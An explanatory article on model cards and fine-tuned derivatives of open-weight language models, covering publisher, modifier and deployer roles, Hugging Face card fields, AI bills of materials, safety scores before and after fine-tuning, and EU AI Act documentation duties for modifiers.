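# Checking model cards and fine-tuned language models before deployment

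## What are model cards, fine-tuned derivatives and supply-chain controls?

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to produce text. Training sets the weights. Training a capable model from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, so most use a model that someone else trained. Some rent access over the internet. Others run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and modify, on their own machines. They often download a version that someone has trained further for a particular task or style, rather than the original.

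Before deploying a fine-tuned model, an organisation can read its model card, a document in which the publisher describes what the model is, how it was made, how it performs and where it should not be used. The organisation can also test the model and compare it with the model it was fine-tuned from.

### Publisher, modifier, deployer

Suppose a laboratory trains a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The laboratory then trains it on instructions paired with good answers, including requests it should refuse. The result is an instruct model, which follows instructions and usually refuses harmful requests. The laboratory uploads the weights and a model card to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for such files. A small software firm downloads the weights, trains the model further on several thousand insurance letters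 and uploads its own version under a new name. An insurer finds that version, reads its page and uses it to answer customers.

The laboratory is the publisher, the software firm is the modifier and the insurer is the deployer. The publisher knows which text went into pretraining, which requests the model learned to refuse and what its own tests found, including any unpublished results, but it doesn't know who will alter the model next. The modifier knows what data it added, exactly which version of the laboratory's model it started from and whether it tested the refusals afterwards, but it can only guess where the model will be used. Only the deployer knows who the customers are, what other systems the model can reach and what harm a bad answer could do, though it usually knows the least about the weights. A company may hold two of these roles. An insurer that does its own further training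 knows its own data and settings, but knows no more about the publisher's than it did before.

Some of what the earlier parties know doesn't reach the later ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and compared the cards of original and modified models. The original's card was about twice as long on average. This suggests that modifiers put less work into documentation than publishers do, although length is a crude measure because a short card can link to a long one. Roughly 30% of the modified models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that training software wrote at least part of the text.

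### How one model becomes another

A modifier starts with a parent model and produces a derivative, which can itself become a parent. A derivative's lineage is the chain of models and datasets it was built from.

Most derivatives are made in one of four ways. One is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset. The training software repeatedly gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. These adjustments can affect more than the subject of the new data, so a model fine-tuned to write insurance letters may also become more likely to answer harmful requests.

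An adapter achieves a similar effect by training far fewer numbers. The modifier leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights that work alongside them. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind, these are two thin matrices for each large weight matrix that the modifier wants to adjust. If the large matrix W has d rows and k columns, the modifier trains a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, where r is a small number such as 8. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the model then computes with W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. An adapter is useless without its parent, so anyone who deploys one has to know exactly which parent it fits. The modifier can also add BA to W permanently and publish the merged model, which looks like any other full-sized model.

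Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, most simply by averaging them. It needs no new data or further training. The merged model has several parent models, and nobody has shaped its behaviour as a whole. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer binary digits (bits). Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes the weights slightly and sometimes changes the model's answers.

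People often call the parent the "base model", but "parent model" is clearer because many researchers reserve "base model" for a model that has had only pretraining and no instruction training. Under Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, modifiers name the parent in a field called `base_model`, and the example entry is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model that was itself fine-tuned from an earlier one. A model without instruction training seldom refuses anything, so a claim that a derivative is "no less safe than its base model" may offer substantial assurance or almost none, depending on which meaning the modifier intended.

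### How many there are

Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 in a family tree that spans five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. The other 128 all descend from two of the five fine-tuned models. A deployer who picks one of those 128 and reads only IBM's model card is reading about a model at least two generations earlier.

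The hub as a whole has grown very quickly. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected a snapshot of 2,942,466 public model records for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Users created 100,576 of these models in 2022, 1,145,805 in 2025, and 632,358 in the part of 2026 that the snapshot covers. The 2022 figure is probably too high, because Hugging Face gives every model older than March 2022 a creation date in that month. Not all the models in the snapshot are language models, and most attract little use, with only 97,940 (about 3%) having more than 100 downloads.

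Derivatives account for a large part of the use as well as the growth. Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026) described a shift among its 13 million users towards making their own fine-tuned models and adapters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reported that models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired answers) accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantized models for 4%. About 7% of downloads were of models that had been modified two or more times.

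Nobody has an exact count of derivatives. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba's own count, as reported by Fortune (2026), was more than 300,000, but it may include models on other platforms. Counts that rely on declared parent models also miss derivatives whose developers didn't list the parent.

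### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They argued that organisations had no way to learn about a model's systematic errors before deploying it. Those errors came to light when the people affected reported them, as when Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. Makers of electronic components had long supplied datasheets with test results under different conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted something similar for machine learning. A model card would describe a model's intended uses in one or two pages and give its test results, broken down by characteristics such as people's age or skin type.

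"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model does one narrow task. The suggested sections included the developer, version and licence but had no entry for a parent model, and few readers in 2018 would have noticed its absence.

By 2022 many large organisations had made model cards a standard part of a release, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, which Mitchell wrote with Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick. The guidebook came with a new template and a tool for people who do not program. The three hoped that one document could serve developers, policymakers and the people a model affects, but acknowledged that this was hard to achieve.

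On Hugging Face a card is a plain text file named README.md, which sits in the same folder as the weights. At its head, between two lines of dashes, there can be a block of labelled fields in a format called YAML, which software can read. For the insurance model it might look like this:

```
---
language: en
license: apache-2.0
base_model: example-lab/model-8b-instruct
base_model_relation: finetune
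---
```

A model card opens with a block of metadata, followed by prose of whatever length the uploader chooses. The hub uses the block to display the licence, link to the parent model and let visitors filter their searches. Uploaders can type the fields by hand, and many training libraries fill some of them in automatically. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters.

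### Controls borrowed from software

Software companies faced a similar problem before AI developers did. A modern program consists largely of components that other people wrote, many of which contain further components, and no buyer can read all the code. A supply-chain control is a check that an organisation makes on a component before relying on it, such as confirming where it came from or that nobody has tampered with it since.

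The control that AI developers have borrowed most directly is the software bill of materials (SBOM). *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in 13 other countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain and defines it as a nested inventory, a list of the ingredients of a piece of software. SBOMs are mainly useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used component. An organisation with good inventories can search them to find which of its products contain that component. If a product's inventory is thorough and doesn't list the component, the organisation can conclude that the flaw does not affect that product. An author can also sign an SBOM digitally so that recipients can confirm that it hasn't been altered. CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of the contents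 as a separate matter.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to a model's parent, its datasets and their licences. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued voluntary guidance on what an AIBOM should contain, including the model's lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from, and a hash of the weights file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it will not match if anyone has changed the file. The guidance allows a model to have several producers, since different companies may have handled pretraining and fine-tuning. An AIBOM overlaps with a model card, and software often generates the AIBOM from the card. According to Erfan and colleagues, a card mainly describes behaviour and intended use, while an AIBOM arranges supply-chain information so that machines can process it.

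Buyers can learn more from a software inventory than deployers can from a model's lineage. A program that includes a faulty library usually includes the fault, so a buyer who finds the library's name in the inventory knows most of what matters. Fine-tuning changes the parent model and may remove its weaknesses, its refusals or both. A deployer who knows the lineage still has to compare the derivative with its parent to find out what changed.

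### Complete, true and safe

The insurer in the example therefore has three questions to answer. Each needs different evidence, and a yes to one doesn't answer the others. The insurer can check whether the card is complete by running a validator, a program that compares a card against a list of required fields. This takes moments and doesn't use the model's weights. To check whether the card is true, the insurer needs evidence from outside the card, such as the model files or the modifier's records. It can learn whether the derivative is still as safe as its parent only by running both models on the same requests and judging the answers.

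A card or inventory can have every field filled in and still contain almost no information. Of the 97,940 AIBOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated from Hugging Face pages, 99.99% had a description, but only 211 had one that was more than placeholder text. They caution that their measurements concern documentation and do not assess a model's safety.

A completed field, such as the licence, can also be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence had changed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Modifiers who replaced it most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has such terms. Some of them may have broken the conditions under which they received the parent. A validator that checks only whether a licence is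 listed will still pass their cards. This weakness was apparent from the start. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) credits Mitchell and colleagues with the observation that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the person who writes it.

A complete and accurate model card does not mean the model is safe. A modifier may fill in every field, name the right parent, describe the insurance letters accurately and copy the laboratory's safety results, clearly labelled as the parent's. If the modifier never tested the derivative's refusals, the card can be accurate even though many of them have been lost. A derivative with an empty card may refuse harmful requests as reliably as its parent does, but a deployer who confirms this by testing will still not know what data went into it or whether the licence permits its use.

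## What should a model card declare?

A model card should give deployers the facts they need to decide whether to use a model and what precautions to take. Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Four of these concern test results. Their sample card for a smile detector mentions that its developers fine-tuned a network pretrained for face recognition, but does not name the network.

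Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* includes most of the same entries and adds the parent model, hardware and carbon emissions. It marks the parent model, the training procedure and the assessment of harm to society as optional. In its course on language models, Hugging Face tells newcomers that the whole card is optional, although some laws and customers require more.

### What each field is for

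The insurer from the earlier example can use the name and version to work out whether a reported fault affects its copy of the model. A description such as "Version 1.2, 14 September 2026, replaces 1.1, which cut long answers short" stays accurate after the next release, while "our latest support model" does not. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so results for one version would mislead users of the other. On Hugging Face, a publisher can link an old model's page to its replacement by adding a `new_version` field to the old model's card.

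A model card should list intended and excluded uses so that the insurer can see whether anyone designed or tested the model for the job the insurer has in mind. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing excluded uses from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples was "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). A deployer can act on a specific limit like that, but not on "do not use for harmful purposes". For the insurance model, a good entry might be "drafts replies about home and motor policies for staff to check; not for deciding claims". An insurer that planned to send the replies unchecked would then know that the model wasn't designed or tested for that use.

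For training data, Hugging Face asks for a sentence or two and a link to a fuller description. The insurer wants to know whether the model has learned from customers like its own and whether the training data might include personal details. "Proprietary customer correspondence" answers neither question. A more useful description would be "6,200 letters from two British insurers, 2021 to 2025, names and policy numbers removed, none about a death or a disputed claim", which a modifier can write without publishing the letters. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some data must stay confidential, but still asked for at least a basic breakdown of the groups in it.

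Evaluation results help a deployer choose between models if the tests resemble its own use. Suppose the modifier reports "92% accuracy". A fuller entry would be "368 of 400 customer questions answered correctly (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 94%); 97% on motor policies and 81% on home policies". An insurer that mainly sells home policies would probably decide differently after reading the fuller entry. A similar breakdown showed that the smile detector documented by Mitchell and colleagues was much more likely to be wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it labelled anyone else that way. Hugging Face recommends such breakdowns, but acknowledges that most authors use the section for overall benchmark scores.

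Authors can also record scores in a form that software can read. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* documentation requires each entry to identify the benchmark, the task and the score. The author may add the exact revision of the test data, the date, a link to the evidence and notes on the set-up, such as whether the model could use tools. A score gets a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service and the entry carries a valid cryptographic token. Anyone may propose a score for someone else's model, and that score appears with a "community" badge. Neither badge indicates whether the benchmark suits the deployer's purpose.

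A model card should declare the model's limitations specifically enough for a deployer to decide which safeguards to build around it. For example, "In 9 of 200 questions about exclusions, the model cited a policy clause that does not exist" gives the insurer a reason to look clauses up in a database instead of trusting the model. "May produce inaccurate or biased output" applies to every language model, so it doesn't help with that decision. In a Hugging Face user study, people named bias, risks and limitations as the hardest and longest section to write, yet it ranked second among the sections that readers look at first.

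Safety test results help the deployer decide whether to add filters, test further or choose a different model. A usable entry gives the number and kind of harmful requests, how many the model answered, who or what judged the answers, and whether the testers tried to get round the refusals. Without these details, a label such as "safety-aligned" could mean almost anything. The entry should also give the rate of over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found technical details far better documented than safety.

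The licence determines whether the insurer may use the model commercially, change it or pass it on. On Hugging Face, an uploader with an unusual licence enters `other` and should add the licence's name and a link, because a deployer can't learn the terms from `other` alone. Even a familiar licence can be an incomplete statement of the terms for a derivative model, since the parent model's terms may still apply. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek releases models that it made by training other developers' models on its own model's outputs. Both the MIT licence and the original models' terms apply to them.

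A contact is the easiest entry to provide and matters most after something has gone wrong. If the card links only to a company's home page, the insurer has to search for someone to tell. A monitored mailbox for safety reports, with a stated response time, avoids that search and helps the insurer judge how much support to expect.

### What a derivative's card must add

Whoever fine-tunes a model should write a new card for it and refer to the parent model's card for whatever still applies. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for the EU's AI Act, recommends this. It also recommends keeping each version of a document unchanged, so that someone investigating an old result can see what the documentation contained at the time.

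The new card has to identify the parent exactly. Hugging Face's `base_model` field takes the name of a repository, whose owner can later replace the files in it. The modifier should also give the commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the repository. Without it, a deployer may compare the derivative with the wrong version of the parent. The field `base_model_relation` has four values: `finetune`, `adapter`, `merge` and `quantized`. If the modifier leaves it out, the hub infers the relation. For a merge, the modifier should list every parent. For a quantized model, Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises documenting how its performance differs from the original's.

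The card should also describe the fine-tuning data and method. "Fine-tuned on customer-service data" leaves out details a safety tester would want, including whether the data contained any examples of refusals, how many times the training software went through it, and whether the modifier changed all the weights or trained an adapter. Han and Takahashi (2026) looked for similar information when they chose fine-tuned models to test in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They had a language model judge whether each of about 1,300 cards for derivative models covered the task, the training method, the dataset and safety.

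The modifier should also declare any change to the prompt template, the fixed format that software applies to a conversation before a chat model receives it. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and often adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. If the modifier trained with one template and the deployer uses another, the model runs under conditions that nobody tested. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues argued in 2024 that templates are crucial to keeping models safe after fine-tuning, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines a similar question for models that learn from another model's outputs. A declaration such as "Uses the parent's template; system prompt replaced, new text attached" is enough for a deployer to reproduce the modifier's set-up.

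People who modify a model sometimes copy the parent model's safety results into the new card. They need to mark those results as out of date, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found differences even between models fine-tuned in the same way. Other parts of the parent's card, such as the list of pretraining data, remain valid.

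Finally, the card should give safety scores from before and after the change, measured on the same requests with the same settings and judging method. "Refuses 95% of harmful requests" could describe an improvement or a serious loss, depending on the parent's score. The card should also report each score separately, because an average can hide losses. Han and Takahashi compared fine-tuned models with their instruct parents on four measures: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. One model, CyberXP_Agent, averaged 3.7 points higher than its parent. It gained 16 points on refusing to help with cyberattacks and 10 on accepting harmless requests, but lost 2 on refusing harmful requests and 10 on knowledge and reasoning.

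### A card for safety alone

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that the safety sections of existing cards often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of what was tested or how the model failed. They propose a separate "safety card" with three main parts.

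The part on heritage covers the parent model and its exact version, any merging and any further pretraining. It also covers models that influenced the new model without contributing weights. A developer may have used another company's model to write training examples, supply answers to imitate or grade the new model's answers. The new model can then pick up that model's refusal habits or blind spots. Chae and colleagues ask the card's author to name such models and estimate how much of the training data came from them. This would fill a gap, since `base_model` has no place for a model that only supplied data.

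Alignment provenance records how the model came to refuse harmful requests. For each stage of training, the author states whether the developers used it and whether the feedback came from people, another model or both. If a model gave the feedback, the author names it and states whether people checked its judgements. The author also discloses any separate filter applied to the model's answers, because a deployer who downloads only the weights doesn't get that filter.

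The third part, operational safety evaluation, covers what the model did when testers tried to misuse it. The card's author describes how the model responded to direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns and deliberate attempts to defeat its safeguards. The author also records the size of the test set, the judge and the date, which makes the answers easier to check. Tick-boxes show whether the developers tested again after each change and compared the model with its parent.

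The card ends with a notice, for anyone who modifies the model, that the results apply only to that release. They may refer to the parent model's safety card but must not copy it word for word, and they should retest after any fine-tuning, even if only with spot checks.

The template's priorities for derivative models are partly wrong. Chae and colleagues put provenance ahead of benchmarks and make numerical safety results optional, so an author can tick the box for a comparison with the parent model without giving any figures. Provenance alone can't show whether a derivative still refuses the requests its parent refused. A deployer that adopts the template should require safety scores from before and after the model was modified.

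### Use policies and licences

Even an excellent model card only informs people. Chae and colleagues argue that it also needs an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model, and a licence that makes the policy binding. They found a use policy for 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

Many developers who do publish a policy undermine it with their choice of licence. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the sample, gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model, and Chae and colleagues argue that it is legally incompatible with a separate list of forbidden uses. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that users encounter only as a link. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in their cards or licences, so a deployer could read both without learning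 that the policy exists. Most of those licences are Apache 2.0.

Chae and colleagues therefore drafted a version of Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached. It lets the licensor end the licence after a serious breach and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to state prominently in its card that they changed the model. They concede that developers of open-weight models can rarely detect violations, and courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights. Even if nobody adopts the new licence, deployers should read all three documents and ask the publisher about any contradiction.

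### The case against longer cards

Declaring all this takes a lot of writing. Hugging Face's instructions are written for a developer, someone trained to analyse the effects of technology on society, and a project organiser, though one person may fill several roles. At a small firm that fine-tunes a model in an afternoon, one person probably fills all three. When Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners about their own templates, seven worried that such comprehensive documents would overwhelm people with a specific job, and eight complained of duplicated information. The interviews also suggested that developers would mostly record what software could log for them as they worked.

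A related objection, drawn from research on nutrition labels and privacy notices, is that compulsory disclosure often burdens companies without informing anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That may be true, but it does little to reduce the burden on the person who writes the card. Chae and colleagues accept that a template can require too much, although their own has dozens of blanks and tick-boxes.

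Long templates also produce boilerplate. Hugging Face offers a button that fills a new card with placeholders, and many authors seem to add nothing more. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted the words in 1.58 million cards. Apart from words such as "the" and "of", the most frequent were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional", most likely because authors left the standard phrase "More Information Needed" and the headings marked "optional" unchanged.

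Templates go out of date as well. Bajcsy and Keyrouz, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose updating them based on what developers write in their model cards. They started from the Zero Draft, a proposed documentation standard that a NIST-convened consortium prepared through workshops. Their software extracts the headings and words from Hugging Face cards and compares them with those in the draft. Words that are common in cards but rare in the draft are candidates for addition, which people then review. Downloading the cards took 18 days and counting the words took 32 hours on a laptop, so an institute could repeat the exercise every few months.

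The first results show a wide gap between the draft and existing model cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted a card as matching if at least one of its headings overlapped with a heading in the draft by a quarter of its length. Even by this very lenient test, only 54% of 39 highly popular models had a card that matched the draft's model template, compared with 35% of 92 more typical models. Some of the word comparisons look unreliable. They list "base", "available" and "benchmarks" among the words that occur in the draft but in none of the 1.58 million cards, which can't be right and suggests an error in processing the text.

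They also asked whether models with better cards are used more. Across 100 models with between 1 and 100,000 downloads, the correlation between a model's download rank and its card's rank by similarity to the draft was 0.33, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Among the most popular models it was close to zero. Chae and colleagues likewise found no link between downloads and the amount of governance documentation in their top 500. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the cards of the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than those of the bottom 1,000. Popular models therefore tend to have better cards than obscure ones, but this is weak evidence that good cards attract users, because well-known laboratories have both more users and more staff to write documentation.

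Bajcsy and Keyrouz's remedy for outdated templates is reasonable, and comparing the draft template with existing cards could also reveal entries that nobody uses. But common practice includes bad habits. Their list of frequent words in cards contains the placeholders, as well as "nan" and "log", which look like leftover output from training software. A template based only on common practice would also cover safety poorly, because *AI Transparency Atlas* found gaps in the safety sections of existing cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz consider human review necessary. It would be sensible to base the wording and the technical fields on common practice, and to let the people who have to approve models decide which safety entries are compulsory.

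### An annotated example

A useful card can still be short. The invented card below describes a customer-support model that the software firm from the earlier example might publish. The last column shows what software can check and what the insurer needs a person or a test to check.

| Field | Entry on the card | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | insurance-support-8b, version 1.2, 14 September 2026 | Software: name, version and valid date present |
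| Parent | example-lab/model-8b-instruct, commit 4f2a91c; relation: finetune | Software: repository and commit exist. Test: weights are consistent with this parent |
| Licence | Apache 2.0; parent also Apache 2.0 | Software: names are valid and agree with the parent's card. Person: terms and any use policy permit the planned use |
| Intended use | Drafting replies about home and motor policies, in English, for staff to check | Person: matches the planned use |
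| Excluded uses | Deciding claims; sending unchecked replies; health and life insurance | Person: the planned use avoids all of these |
| Fine-tuning data | 6,200 letters with names removed, dataset revision 88d0e1b; no examples of refusals | Software: dataset and revision exist. Person: content is suitable and lawful to use |
| Method | LoRA, rank 8, three passes over the data, merged into the weights | Software: settings present. Person: training records agree |
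| Prompt template | Same as parent; system prompt replaced, text attached | Software: template file matches the parent's. Test: model behaves as described with the new prompt |
| Accuracy | 368 of 400 questions correct; motor 267 of 275, home 101 of 125 | Software: figures add up. Test: repeat on the insurer's own questions |
| Known limitation | Cited a non-existent clause in 9 of 200 questions about exclusions | Test: repeat with the insurer's policies |
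| Parent's safety results | Do not apply to this version | Person: no copied results elsewhere on the card |
| Harmful requests answered | Parent 6 of 400; this model 19 of 400; same requests, settings and judge model | Software: both figures present. Test: run both models again |
| Harmless requests refused | Parent 22 of 400; this model 14 of 400; same conditions | Software: both figures present. Test: run both models again |
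| Contact | Monitored mailbox for safety reports; reply within two working days | Software: address present. Person: send a message |

A validator would pass this card because every field has an entry in the right form. The insurer's reviewer should still examine the figures for harmful requests, because the fine-tuned model answered about three times as many of them as its parent. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable for a system that drafts letters for staff to check.

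## Which declarations do laws and buyers require, and from whom?

A modifier who publishes a card as full as the one above usually does so voluntarily. The European Union, California and New York have laws on documenting AI models, but they apply mainly to companies that train large models themselves. The US government also asks its language model suppliers for documentation.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

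The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to document them. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, free or for a fee. Uploading a model to a public hub counts as putting it on the market, and the provider may be based anywhere in the world.

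The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these obligations, which it enforces. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computation its training took. The research group Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that may be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

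Article 53 of the Act gives providers four documentation duties:

| What the provider must produce | Who receives it | Required for an exempt open-source release? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Authorities, on request | No |
| Information for companies that build the model into their own systems (Annex XII) | Those companies | No |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Publication not required | Yes |
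| A summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

None of these has to be a model card, although a good card could contain most of what Annex XII requires. The annex's list includes the intended tasks, any acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture, the licence, instructions for integrating the model and information about the training data. It has no entry for a parent model or safety test results. Article 53 requires enough information for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a provider that hid a serious weakness could be in breach, but the annex doesn't specify what the provider should measure.

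The documentation for authorities is more detailed, but the insurer in the running example has no right to see it. Article 53 includes evaluation results in this documentation, but Annex XI itemises them, along with adversarial testing, only for models with systemic risk, the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form combines the two annexes and marks whether each entry is for the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI), national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories commit to keeping the form up to date and publishing contact details for requests. The Commission expects providers who don't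 follow the code to explain how they comply by other means, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to fix or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model can file a complaint against the model's provider. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, including many that are popular for fine-tuning, such as IBM's Granite 3.1 from December 2024.

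### The exemption for open-source releases

Many publishers of open-weight models can skip the first two duties in the table, but not for models with systemic risk. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

The Commission reads these conditions fairly strictly. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Publishers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model or offer it only on their own platform to people who pay or see advertisements. However, the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A publisher may therefore be able to keep the exemption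 with a narrow acceptable use policy of the kind discussed in the previous section.

The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to integrate it. So a publisher who uploads weights with an empty card and documents the model nowhere else doesn't qualify, whatever the licence.

The Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are already highly transparent. Anyone can read a model's architecture from its files, but open models are much less transparent about their training data, as the Commission acknowledges, so open-source publishers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The same reasoning applies to safety tests, since nobody can tell from the weights which tests the publisher ran or what the results were, but the Act doesn't require publishers to release a summary of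 them.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who must comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

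For most large language models, a modifier can estimate the number of operations with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The insurance model on the sample card has 8 billion parameters. Suppose the laboratory trained its parent on 15 trillion tokens. The modifier then trained it on 6,200 letters of about 540 tokens each, in three passes, for a total of about 10 million tokens.

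- Training the parent: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000. Training a LoRA adapter takes less computation still, because the software doesn't calculate updates for the parent's weights. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so to cross the threshold the modifier would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the number the laboratory used. A company that continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens of its own documents would reach 2% of the threshold.

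If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the parent's training computation, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the parent has systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 70,000 times the computation used for the insurance fine-tuning.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as primarily forward-looking. The Commission expects a modification of that size to involve a lot of new data and change the model enough to justify separate documentation. It chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models wouldn't be at a disadvantage. A modifier who meets the test has to document only the modification and the new data, unless the parent model has systemic risk. The modifier then also takes on the additional duties for such models, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

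The amount of computation used in training is a reasonable guide to how much new material a model has learned, but a poor guide to whether it still refuses harmful requests. The model on the invented card lost refusals after a training run far too small to count under the computation test. That test is only indicative, and the European Commission promises to assess individual cases, so a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk could in principle make someone a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers become providers through fine-tuning only in exceptional circumstances, and that most fine-tuning won't trigger the obligations. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

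The test also works badly for long lineages. It compares a modification with the original model, so five companies could each make a small change in turn and produce a very different model without any of them becoming a provider. Merging is harder to classify because it takes almost no computation itself. The Commission tells developers to include the computation used to produce all the merged weights when they estimate a model's cumulative total, but doesn't say whether they should do the same for the one-third test.

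### High-risk systems

Article 25's separate rule for high-risk AI systems does not depend on computation. A system is a product built around one or more models, and the Act treats it as high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes. One of these is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An insurer that repurposed a general-purpose chat system to price health policies would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had not changed the model's weights. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

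The new provider then needs information from the original one. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so what it says about excluded uses can determine how much help the insurer gets.

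The amended Article 25 also requires companies that supply AI models for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a laboratory could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

The insurer has some time to find out, because the same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as insurance pricing and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), in June the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

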